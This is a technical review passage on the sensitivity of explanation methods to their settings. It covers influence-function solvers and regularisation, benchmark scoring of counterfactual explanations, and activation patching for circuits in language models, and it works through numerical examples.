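Conjugate gradient solves the equation (H + λI)v = q by finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. At each step it moves to the lowest point along a new direction, chosen so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. With exact arithmetic it would solve the two-direction example in two steps, but a network with millions of parameters could need millions of steps, so users stop much earlier. It also works poorly when each step uses a different small batch of data.

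LiSSA works with small batches. It starts from v₀ = q and repeats

vₜ = q + vₜ₋₁ − (H + λI)vₜ₋₁ / s

where each step estimates H from a new batch. After T steps, vₜ divided by s is the answer. The user chooses the scaling s, the depth T and the batch size.

Each LiSSA step multiplies the remaining error in each direction by 1 − (curvature + λ)/s. If the scaling s is too small for the steepest direction, the error in that direction grows. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) estimated the largest curvature of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet at about 270. With a scaling of 5, each step would multiply the error in that direction by about −53.

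A larger scaling is safe but slow in flat directions. In the example, with λ = 0.0001 and s = 20, the steep direction is correct to within 0.1% after ten steps. In the flat direction, each step multiplies the error by 0.999945, so after 1,000 steps LiSSA gives a weight of 49 instead of 909, which is about 95% too low. It would need about 84,000 steps to come within 1%.

Stopping early therefore acts as hidden regularisation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after T steps is roughly the same as adding s/T to λ. Here s/T is 20/1,000 = 0.02, or 200 times the λ that a paper would report. Adding it gives a weight of 1/0.0211 ≈ 47, close to the 49 that LiSSA reaches.

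The hidden term can also make a sensitivity analysis misleading. If λ rises to 0.01 with the same scaling and depth, LiSSA's weight on the flat direction falls only from 49 to 38, while the exact weight falls from 909 to 91. A researcher who varied λ at this depth could conclude that it hardly matters.

Solver error is easy to detect without retraining. Multiplying the solver's answer by H + λI should return q, but in the flat direction LiSSA's answer returns only about 5% of it. This check can't help choose λ, because the exact answer for any λ passes.

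Klochkov and Liu derive the solver settings from the curvature. The largest curvature determines the scaling, and the ratio of the total to the largest curvature determines the minimum batch size. The number of steps grows in proportion to s/λ. For Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they recommend at least 2,000 steps with λ = 5. The same rule would require about a million steps with λ = 0.01, so a number of steps that suits one λ may be far too small for another.

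### Replacing the matrix

Other methods replace H with a matrix that is easier to invert. The empirical Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ over the training examples. It needs only first derivatives and never has negative curvature. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats the network as linear. For large networks, K-FAC approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix one layer at a time, as a product of two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and corrects the curvature along each.

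TRAK and a similar method, LoGra, compress each gradient to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, so the matrix is small enough to invert directly. TracIn doesn't use the matrix and instead adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints saved during training.

More computing time removes the error of conjugate gradient, and that of LiSSA if the batches are large enough. It doesn't remove the difference between H and a matrix used in its place, just as it can't correct path-dependent Tree SHAP.

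### How much the settings matter

Wang and colleagues varied the settings of six methods: three versions of influence functions (explicit inverse, conjugate gradient and LiSSA), TracIn, TRAK and LoGra. They used handwritten digits with a small network, photographs of two classes with a ResNet-9, and Wikipedia text with GPT-2. In each experiment they varied one or two settings and kept the others at their defaults.

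The measure was the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and train a new model on each. They record each model's output on a test example and predict that output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is Spearman's ρ between the predicted and actual outputs, usually averaged over many test examples.

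Wang and colleagues used 50 retrained models. With 50 subsets, a useless method's scores for single test examples would average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so small differences in LDS are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The LDS also ignores the size of the predicted effects, because it uses only ranks. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) notes that influence functions often capture the pattern of removal effects but badly underestimate their size.

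Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions with conjugate gradient. Some of that gain may come from solving the equation more accurately rather than from a better choice of equation, because the solver runs for only ten steps by default and a larger λ makes the equation easier to solve in few steps. Repeating the sweep with enough steps for the solver to converge at every λ would separate the two effects.

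The defaults, which Wang and colleagues took from the original papers, make comparisons between methods hard to interpret. The regularisation strength λ is 0 for TRAK, 0.00001 for the explicit inverse, 0.001 for LiSSA and LoGra, and 0.01 for conjugate gradient. The explicit inverse and conjugate gradient compute the same formula, but a benchmark that kept these defaults would compare them at values of λ a thousand times apart. The explicit inverse also covers only the last layer of the network, to save memory. LiSSA's default scaling of 5 and depth of 1,000 implicitly add 0.005 to its regularisation, five times its stated λ.

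Papers rarely discuss how long the model has trained when researchers compute its attributions, and the best training length also differed between tasks. Using the model after five epochs (passes through the data) gave the best LDS on the digits but a poor one on the photographs. More training sometimes lowered the LDS, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question.

Some methods look less sensitive than this, but the range of λ tested matters. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1 for four methods on two image datasets. Results for the proposed method and one rival stayed nearly constant, while those for the other two were less stable. Varying λ for the rivals as well is good practice, but the range excludes values below 0.005, where most of the interval over which conjugate gradient's score tripled lies.

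### The TRAK projection puzzle

TRAK compresses gradients with a random matrix P that has one column for each dimension it keeps, and it replaces the curvature matrix F with the much smaller PᵀFP. Keeping more dimensions lowered TRAK's LDS until Wang and colleagues also tuned the regularisation strength λ, even though more dimensions preserve more of each gradient and so should improve the attributions.

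Compression partly substitutes for λ because it mixes flat directions with steeper ones, but it also discards information. Suppose we compress the two-direction example to one dimension that mixes both directions equally. The curvature along it is (10 + 0.001)/2 ≈ 5, so the weight is only about 0.2, even with λ = 0. If we keep both dimensions, the flat direction has a weight of 1,000, and any noise in that part of the gradient dominates the score.

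TRAK sets λ = 0 by default and usually uses 512 dimensions. Wang and colleagues got poor scores when they combined a small λ with 8,192 dimensions. The choice of λ mattered more with more dimensions, and the same was true of LoGra.

Some invented scores show why changing one setting at a time fails here:

| | 512 dimensions | 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Small λ | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Large λ | 0.31 | 0.40 |

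From the top left corner, increasing λ alone gains only 0.01, and adding dimensions alone loses 0.15. Neither result gives much reason to change the settings, but making both changes together gains 0.10. The separate effects add up to −0.14, and the interaction is the difference between that sum and the actual gain, 0.24.

A comparison that used 8,192 dimensions and TRAK's default λ would therefore have made the method look worse than it is, especially if the other method had been tuned. Theory would have suggested testing these two settings together, since both control how much the flat directions count. LiSSA's depth and scaling also control this.

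### Choosing λ when every score needs retraining

In one experiment, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 a thousand times to compute the LDS. Someone who wants to explain a single large model doesn't have the compute to fine-tune it that many times, so they can't use the LDS to choose λ.

The computation required is a weaker excuse for benchmark authors, because they can use the same retrained models to score every λ, depth and projection size. Those models depend on the data subsets and the training procedure but not on the attribution method, so each new setting after the first requires only a new set of attributions. Wang and colleagues ran their whole sweep in about 100 hours on four A100 graphics processors, not counting retraining, and they reused some models that others had already trained.

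For users without retrained models, they propose a way to choose λ from the original model alone. It applies to influence functions with the empirical Fisher matrix F. For a test example with output gradient q, define

tₖ = qᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFq

for k = 1, 2 and 3, and then

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ × t₃)

The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1. For each candidate λ, the procedure averages ξ over some test examples. It then picks the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

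Wang and colleagues assume that, for typical test examples, the squared gradient in each direction is roughly proportional to the curvature there. If it is exactly proportional in the two-direction example, ξ is 0.02 at λ = 0.0001, 0.35 at λ = 0.01 and almost 1 at λ = 0.1. It reaches 0.5 near λ = 0.014, so the procedure would choose a λ close to that.

The theory supports only part of the procedure. It shows that a version of the LDS rises with λ as long as a second quantity is larger than ξ. This quantity also lies between 0 and 1 when the influence estimates point the right way. Computing it requires retraining, so the procedure uses 0.5 instead. That value comes from experiments, apparently the same ones used to validate the procedure, though 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

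The analysis also replaces Spearman's correlation with Pearson's and assumes that the LDS rises to a single peak as λ grows. The proof that the LDS rises at first assumes that test examples resemble the training data. It also requires further technical conditions, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge do not always hold strictly.

Even so, in six tests, ranging from logistic regression on digits to a transformer trained on piano music, the procedure chose a λ that was generally much better than zero and often close to the best, both for the Fisher version and for TRAK. The simpler rule of setting λ to a fixed quantile of the curvatures did not work consistently for any quantile. The experiments did not cover conjugate gradient or LiSSA, where hidden regularisation could shift the best value. A procedure like this could also make comparisons fairer, because authors can apply it to every method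 before they see any scores.

### Are influence functions fragile?

In an earlier dispute, solver error and the choice of target were mixed up. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence estimates on networks from small classifiers up to ImageNet scale. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their quality also depended on the test example, the stochastic approximation and weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters.

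Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined the metrics and procedures of the earlier experiments and attributed part of these estimates' failure to the design of the evaluation. Retraining with a new random seed can change a network far more than removing one example does, so an estimate may disagree with a single retraining run mainly because that run is noisy.

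*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) offers a different target. With the Gauss–Newton matrix, influence functions approximate the parameters θ that minimise

(average change in outputs) + ε × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ stands for the trained parameters and ε is the extra weight on z, negative if we remove it. The first term uses a measure called the Bregman divergence, which is zero when the outputs stay the same. This target, the proximal Bregman response function, doesn't require the original training to have converged. If we also treat the network as linear near θˢ, the match with the influence formula is exact.

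This gives λ a clear meaning as the penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, and so as a constraint on the answer.

The reply explains what influence functions compute, but it doesn't refute the original complaint. Someone who wants to know what would have happened without a training example is asking about retraining, and the new target may not predict that well. The LDS is a reasonable compromise because it tests predictions against retrained models but removes many examples at once, which makes the effect easier to distinguish from noise.

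Part of the problem also comes from the solver. Klochkov and Liu point out that users often chose LiSSA's settings with no guidance. When Klochkov and Liu derived the settings from the curvature instead, LiSSA's results agreed with the proximal response.

### Do better approximations give better attributions?

If influence functions estimate something slightly different from the effect of retraining, computing them more accurately might not help. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using small networks trained on 1,797 images of digits, for which they could compute the Hessian itself. They replaced it step by step with matrices that take less computation. To compute the LDS for each network, they trained about 5,000 models, with 50 seeds for each of 100 subsets.

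The Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by a version that ignores links between layers, then EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. For a network with eight layers, the table shows how much each replacement contributed to the total error in the matrix and to the total fall in LDS:

| Replacement | Error, 10 epochs | Fall in LDS, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Fall in LDS, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
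| Hessian by Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Links between layers dropped | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Layers approximated by EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC by K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The size of the error in the matrix is a poor predictor of the damage to the attributions. Early in training, the Gauss–Newton step caused 4% of the error but 72% of the fall in LDS. EK-FAC had a much larger error but slightly improved the LDS at that stage, which is a small exception to the general order.

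Hong and colleagues set λ to zero because they thought a nonzero value would bias the comparison. Instead, they ignored every direction with an absolute curvature below 0.0001. Like λ, this threshold limits the influence of low-curvature directions, but it does so abruptly. A direction with curvature 0.00011 gets a weight of about 9,000, while one with curvature 0.00009 gets none. Since the matrices assign different curvatures, the same threshold may remove a direction under K-FAC and keep it under Gauss–Newton. Hong and colleagues say that sensitivity to the threshold is unknown. Testing other thresholds would require only new attributions, because the retrained models already exist.

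Wang, Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with larger networks. Their solver, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it with a few hundred LiSSA-like steps, using EK-FAC to speed up progress in flat directions. On photographs with a ResNet-9, ASTRA reached an LDS of 0.6 when they averaged its scores over several trained networks, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. They gave both methods the same λ, so much of the gain probably came from solver accuracy, although averaging also contributed.

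They also found that leaving out the flat directions lowered the LDS. The TRAK result suggests that these directions carry useful information, but that an inaccurate solver or a tiny λ can turn them mostly into noise. This would explain why a larger λ, which gives them less weight, still produced the threefold gain.

A better matrix may not help in every use. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type language models with and without the sentences that contain a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. In their experience, EK-FAC's correction did not clearly improve on K-FAC. They compressed the gradients and measured retrieval of relevant sentences instead of LDS, so their result doesn't contradict that of Hong and colleagues. But an advantage on small digit classifiers is weak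 evidence that language models would benefit too.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids inverting the Hessian by randomly sampling parameters near the trained ones, and reports results comparable to those of the best classical methods. This approach still needs a sensitivity analysis, because the sampler has its own settings, such as step size and number of samples.

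## Counterfactual explanations: constraints, distances and optimisers

With influence functions, stopping the solver early acts like changing the regularisation, so numerical error is hard to separate from the choice of target. Counterfactual explanations make the separation easier, because their target quantity is an explicit optimisation problem. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that gets a different decision. Formally, it is the x′ that minimises

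d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the desired decision, and x′ in A(x)

where d is a distance and A(x) is the set of inputs that someone starting at x could reach. The constraints define A(x). They can fix a feature such as age, restrict a feature to a range or a direction (people can gain a doctorate but not lose one), cap the number of features that change (sparsity), or require the new input to resemble real data (plausibility).

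### Two features, three answers

Suppose a bank approves a loan when 2·x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4, and an applicant starts at (0, 0). With straight-line distance, the shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so it runs in the direction (2, 1). At (2t, t), 2·x₁ + x₂ equals 5t, which reaches 4 when t = 0.8, so the nearest counterfactual is (1.6, 0.8).

If we instead minimise the sum of the changes, the answer is (2, 0), because each unit of x₁ raises the score by 2 and each unit of x₂ by only 1. If x₁ can't change, the answer is (0, 4) under either distance.

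| Answer | Straight-line distance | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 | 2.4 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 4), with x₁ fixed | 4 | 4 |

The first two methods minimise different measures, so their ranking depends on which measure a benchmark reports. The first is ahead by about 11% on straight-line distance, and the second is ahead by about 17% on the sum of changes. Neither solver made an error. The third answer looks far worse than both, but it is the only one an applicant who can't change x₁ could use.

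The units also matter. If x₂ typically varies three times as much as x₁, we might divide each change by its feature's typical spread. The distance to (2, 0) would still be 2, but the distance to (0, 4) would fall to 4/3, so the advice would be to change x₂ instead.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter and colleagues, popularised the approach and shows the same effect on real data. A small neural network predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above the mean. The counterfactual had to bring this prediction to the mean. With plain squared distance, it lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With each feature scaled by its standard deviation, it instead lowered the exam score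 to 34 and barely changed the grade average. For another student, the plain distance gave a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

For both Black students in the example, the counterfactuals included changing their race to white. Holding race constant would make the counterfactuals more useful as advice, but it would also remove the evidence that the prediction depends on race. An applicant and an auditor may therefore need different constraints for the same classifier.

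### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Plain gradient descent can't enforce a condition such as "the loan gets approved". The Wachter method therefore minimises

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the prediction is close enough to the target. The weight λ sets a trade-off, much like the weight on mask size in Meaningful Perturbation.

In the loan example, with a target of 4 and squared straight-line distance, the exact minimum has a score of 20λ / (5λ + 1), which is 3.33 at λ = 1, 3.92 at λ = 10 and 3.99 at λ = 100. The score stays below 4 for every finite λ, so the bank would still reject the applicant even if the solver found the exact minimum. Researchers can aim slightly past the threshold or accept a small tolerance, but both add a setting that affects the distance. In the 2017 paper's diabetes example, the target was a risk score of 0.5 and the printed answers score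 0.51. If a clinic treated everyone above 0.5 as high risk, that difference would decide whether the answer worked.

Penalties are also a poor substitute for fixing a feature. If we multiply the x₁ term in the distance by w instead of ruling out changes to x₁, the answer under squared distance still changes x₁ by 8 / (w + 4), which is about 0.08 even at w = 100. With the sum of changes, the answer stays at (2, 0) for any w below 2 and jumps to (0, 4) above it. A penalty on changing age could therefore still produce advice that requires an applicant to be slightly younger, or have no effect until it passes a level that depends on the classifier.

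### Searching for an answer and proving one

The Wachter method starts from several random points and keeps the best result, because the loss can have local minima. Wachter et al. (2017) call the choice of optimiser "relatively unimportant" and use only Adam in their experiments. On a neural network, a search like this can't prove that no nearer counterfactual exists.

DiCE looks for several counterfactuals at once. It uses gradient descent to balance closeness to the original against diversity within the set, according to *CARLA*, a benchmark of 11 methods (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021). In the loan example, (2, 0) and (0, 4) would make a useful pair. Their average sum of changes is 3, against 2 for the nearest answer alone, so a benchmark that averages distances would score DiCE worse for returning both. Pawelczyk and colleagues avoided this by generating only one DiCE counterfactual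 per person, so their results don't measure how well it produces diverse sets.

Integer programming can prove that a counterfactual is the nearest one. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) apply it to linear classifiers in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They list the allowed changes to each feature and give each change a penalty. Yes-or-no variables pick at most one change per feature, and a constraint requires the total score to reach the threshold. The solver discards a group of combinations when none of them can have a lower penalty than the best answer so far. It returns either the allowed combination with the lowest penalty or a proof that no allowed combination reaches the threshold. This took less than 0.1 seconds in their experiments.

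Such a proof is valuable when no answer exists. If x₁ is fixed and x₂ can't exceed 3, the loan applicant has no way to get approval. An integer-programming solver would prove this, while gradient descent would find no answer and the user couldn't tell whether it had missed one.

However, the proof covers only the problem given to the solver. If both features can change only in whole units, the nearest answer by straight-line distance becomes (2, 0), because (1.6, 0.8) is not on the list. Ustun and colleagues note that a fine enough list avoids this.

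Karimi and colleagues published a method in 2020 that offers similar guarantees for some nonlinear models. It translates the model and the constraints into logical formulas, then uses a satisfiability solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance. By repeatedly narrowing that distance, it finds the nearest counterfactual to within a chosen tolerance. Exact solvers become slow on large networks, but on small problems they can provide a reference for approximate methods, as exact Shapley values do. The gap between a heuristic's distance and the exact minimum is solver error, provided both use the same distance function and constraints.

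Some benchmark results for exact solvers are weak evidence about the solvers themselves. Pawelczyk and colleagues applied Ustun's method to neural networks by first replacing each network with a linear approximation from LIME, so the solver's proof applied only to the approximation. The resulting method, AR-LIME, changed the network's decision for only 28% of people in a census dataset about income and 7% in a credit dataset.

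Even with logistic regression, which needs no approximation, Ustun's method succeeded for only 52% and 39% of people in these two datasets, and for nobody in a third. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that the optimal action often failed to change the prediction. An exact solver should return only actions that change the prediction of the classifier it was given, so the solver and the test probably used slightly different versions of the problem. These success rates are therefore weak evidence against integer programming.

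A better solver can also give a worse explanation. For image classifiers, the nearest image with a different label often differs from the original by a pattern too faint for people to see. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the example of a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". They argue that clearly changing the mouth explains more than a smaller change to many unrelated pixels. If they are right, a shorter distance indicates a better explanation only when the constraints rule out useless answers.

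### When benchmarks drop failed searches

A failed search has no counterfactual, so it has no distance to average. Many benchmarks leave it out, which favours methods that fail on difficult cases. Here is an invented example with four people:

| Person | Nearest possible | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | failed |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | failed |
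| Average over successes | | 2.75 | 1.80 |

Method A does better for every person, but method B has the lower average because it fails for the two people farthest from the boundary.

Published results show signs of this problem. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets. AReS, which seeks a single change that works for everyone, gave closer counterfactuals than its rivals when it succeeded, but its success rate was only 17% on the census data. T-CREx, which works on subgroups, also gave closer counterfactuals than its rival and had very low success rates. The closeness may be linked to the failures, but we can't tell how strongly without comparing the methods on the same people.

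Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, show how much the treatment of failures can matter. They tested whether counterfactuals still work after someone retrains or otherwise changes the classifier, and call the share that survive robustness. These are some of their results on a dataset about wine quality:

| Method | Distance | Robustness, successes only | Robustness, all requests |
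|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR-LIME | 0.407 | 93.1% | 67.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.719 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| RobX, balanced | 0.802 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| RNCE | 0.857 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| RobX, strict | 1.300 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

ROAR-LIME produced an answer for every request, but only 72.8% of its answers changed the original classifier's decision. Among those answers, it beat the simple nearest-neighbour baseline by 11 points, but it trailed by 14 points when failures were included. Its short distance is also calculated only from successful cases.

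Papers define success rate differently. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) defines validity as a share of the counterfactuals generated, and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines it as a share of individuals. If a method returns one counterfactual each for 60 of 100 people and 57 of those counterfactuals are valid, its validity is 95% under the first definition and 57% under the second.

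One remedy is to compare distances only for cases where every method succeeded, as *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) does. This makes the comparison fair for those cases but leaves out the difficult ones, and a single method that often fails can remove most of the cases. With AR-LIME in the comparison, for example, at most 7% of the people in the credit dataset would remain.

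The same medical paper also uses a better measure, the share of images for which a method finds a counterfactual within a given distance. An image with no counterfactual counts as a failure at every distance limit. On pictures of skin lesions, the paper's own method had the highest success rate at small limits, but three rivals had higher rates at larger ones, which an average distance would not have shown.

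### How much does the optimiser matter?

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (June 2026), Gemou, Gamba and colleagues compared pretrained networks that turn images or text into vectors. They trained a linear classifier on each network's vectors and searched for counterfactuals in the same vector space. The search takes gradient steps towards the second most likely class. It must stay within a trust region, a set radius around its starting point, and it stops when the classifier's decision changes or the iteration budget runs out. They ranked the networks by how often the search succeeded.

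They then changed one search setting at a time and calculated Spearman's ρ between the new ranking and the default one. Switching the optimiser between SGD, Adam and AdamW affected the ranking least. Changing the step size or the trust region affected it more. Smaller iteration budgets also lowered the agreement, while larger ones gave rankings similar to the default.

Gemou and colleagues conclude that the rankings are broadly stable, but for four of their five datasets they list only three networks each. If the rankings cover only those networks, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers ρ from 1 to 0.5, so the correlations are a coarse measure of stability.

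More importantly, the study ranks models, not explanation methods. It used the same search for every model and tested whether the ranking held when that search changed. It doesn't show whether a ranking of two counterfactual methods would hold when each method's settings change.

The search problem was also unusually easy for an optimiser. The goal is to raise the score of the target class, and a linear classifier's score has the same gradient everywhere, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The choice of optimiser could matter more on a neural network.

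The constant gradient also helps explain why the other settings matter. With a constant gradient, plain gradient descent moves in a straight line, and its reach is the number of steps times the step size times the length of the gradient, unless the trust region stops it earlier. If a search can take 100 steps of 0.01, its reach is 1. With a trust region of radius 2, widening the region would change nothing, but doubling the step size would double the reach. The step size and the trust region's radius therefore interact, as regularisation and the number of dimensions did in TRAK.

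For a linear classifier with two classes, researchers can calculate the straight-line distance to the decision boundary without a search. It equals the gap between the two class scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient. In the loan example, the score is 4 short of the threshold and its gradient is (2, 1), so the distance is 4/√5 ≈ 1.79. Gemou and colleagues already calculate this distance to predict which searches will succeed. Comparing it with the trust region would show which failures were unavoidable and which came from the search.

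Their average distance has a different flaw from the one in the four-person example. It includes failed searches and counts the distance each one moved before stopping. A failed search therefore never counts for more than the radius of the trust region, even if the nearest counterfactual is much farther away.

The classifier was a large source of variation. When Gemou and colleagues retrained only the linear classifier from new random starting values, success rates varied by 6 to 59 percentage points, depending on the dataset and network. Accuracy usually changed little, varying by only 2 points where success rates varied most. A benchmark that trains one classifier per dataset does not measure this variation.

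Comparisons of explanation methods can vary the search budget too. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports success rates for three methods with 100, 200 and 300 simulation runs, and plots the average distance against the number of runs. Readers can then check whether a method does better only because the others stopped too soon.

### What benchmarks hold fixed

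Pawelczyk and colleagues tested all 11 methods on the same three datasets and two types of classifier, with the same lists of features that should not change. But some of the methods can't hold a feature fixed. The table shows results for the neural network on the credit data, where age was the only fixed feature. CEM and Wachter use gradient descent, and Growing Spheres tries random points at increasing distances.

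| Method | Can hold age fixed | Success rate | Answers that changed age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | Yes | 7% | 29% |
| CEM | No | 100% | 65% |
| DiCE | Yes | 100% | 27% |
| Growing Spheres | Yes | 100% | 17% |
| Wachter | No | 100% | 71% |

CEM did best of these methods on the sum of changes, but it had two advantages unrelated to the quality of its solver. It was free to change age, and its loss puts a weight of 0.9 on the sum of changes. The methods that can hold age fixed also changed it in some cases, which suggests that the constraint wasn't always in force. A fair ranking by distance would need every method to solve the same constrained problem.

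The tuning was also uneven. Pawelczyk and colleagues searched over settings for CEM, DiCE and several others, but for Wachter they list only a single learning rate and starting λ. With the neural network on the census data, Wachter succeeded for only 50% of people. Kostrzewa and Zięba tried six combinations of λ and learning rate, and the same method succeeded in at least 99.9% of cases on each of their four datasets. The data and networks differ, so tuning may not explain the whole gap, but the 50% is a doubtful measure of what the method can do.

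Furman and colleagues standardise more of the experiment, including data splits, preprocessing, classifiers, constraints and measures. They cite Guidotti's 2024 review and benchmark for the view that counterfactuals need several measures instead of one score, and their own results support it. CADEX gave the closest counterfactuals, DiCE changed the fewest features, and PPCEF and CCHVAE did well on plausibility. (Their table credits CCHVAE to the 2020 paper by Karimi and colleagues, but it is an autoencoder method, so its results say nothing about the satisfiability solver.)

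Using the same choices for every method removes one source of unfairness, but it doesn't show whether the ranking depends on those choices. For example, Furman and colleagues measure plausibility with a normalising flow, a model that estimates how likely an input is. PPCEF also uses a flow to guide its search, so part of its advantage may come from being scored with the same kind of model. Scoring plausibility with a different kind of density model would test this.

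Kostrzewa and Zięba vary more conditions than the other two benchmarks do. They test each counterfactual against 200 changed versions of the classifier, produced by eight kinds of change, and repeat everything for five base networks per dataset. The kind of change matters greatly. On breast cancer data, 94% of the counterfactuals from the APΔS method survived small changes to the network's parameters, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start.

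The benchmark also includes RobX with two thresholds for how stable a counterfactual must be, and the choice of threshold changes its rank. On the wine data, RobX with the balanced threshold gave closer counterfactuals than RNCE (a distance of 0.802 against 0.857), but with the strict threshold its counterfactuals were much more distant (1.300) and robustness barely changed. The other robust methods have only one setting each in the main comparison, and the benchmark doesn't test fixed features.

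## Circuits in language models: what replaces the parts that are removed

A counterfactual method can list its constraints explicitly, such as the features that may not change. In research on language models, the choice of what to put in place of removed components often implicitly sets part of the question, although it looks like a technical detail.

A language model such as GPT-2 is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Components pass their outputs to later ones along connections called edges. A circuit is a subset of the components or edges that supposedly carries out a particular task. The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Ana and Tom went to the office, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Ana". Kevin Wang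 and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2023, and much of the later work re-examines it.

### Patching and the faithfulness ratio

Activation patching tests whether a component matters by replacing its activity, the numbers it outputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first saves every component's activity on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The second uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activity with the activity saved from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark.

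To test a whole circuit, researchers usually work in the other direction. They run the model on a clean prompt, replace everything outside the circuit, and measure how much of the model's performance is left. The score m is often the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. The faithfulness ratio is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

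It equals 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component replaced. It can also fall outside that range.

Here are invented scores for two circuits of the same size under two removal rules:

| | Average activity | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Nothing kept | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Circuit A | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Circuit B | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Faithfulness of A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
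| Faithfulness of B | 0.70 | 0.60 |

For circuit A with zeros, f is (1.3 + 0.5) / (4.0 + 0.5) = 0.40, half its score with averages. Using zeros also changes which circuit scores higher. An average over many IOI prompts keeps what those prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next, while zeros remove this too. Circuit B might contain components that detect that a name comes next, in place of some that determine which of the two names it is.

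### The other choices

The removal rule is one of several choices that a paper has to make:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Replacement activity | Zeros, an average, or activity from another prompt (resampling) |
| How to corrupt a prompt | Add noise to the key words, or swap them for similar words |
| Score | Logit difference, probability of the answer, or divergence between the full output distributions |
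| What to replace | Whole components (nodes) or single connections (edges) |
| Where to replace it | At every position in the text or only at specific ones |
| Size of the circuit | A fixed number of edges, an importance threshold, or a range of sizes |

The size limit is a constraint. The score is a test setting when researchers use it to evaluate a finished circuit, but part of the explanation method when they use it to find one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same.

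### Noise or a swapped word

An earlier study used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in the MLP blocks of its early-middle layers, at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped words. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, though, swapping gave the sharper result.

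The score affected the conclusion too. The table shows the total effect at the last token of the subject divided by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token appears to matter more than the middle tokens in three of the four combinations. The exception is noise with the logit difference, which gives the opposite result.

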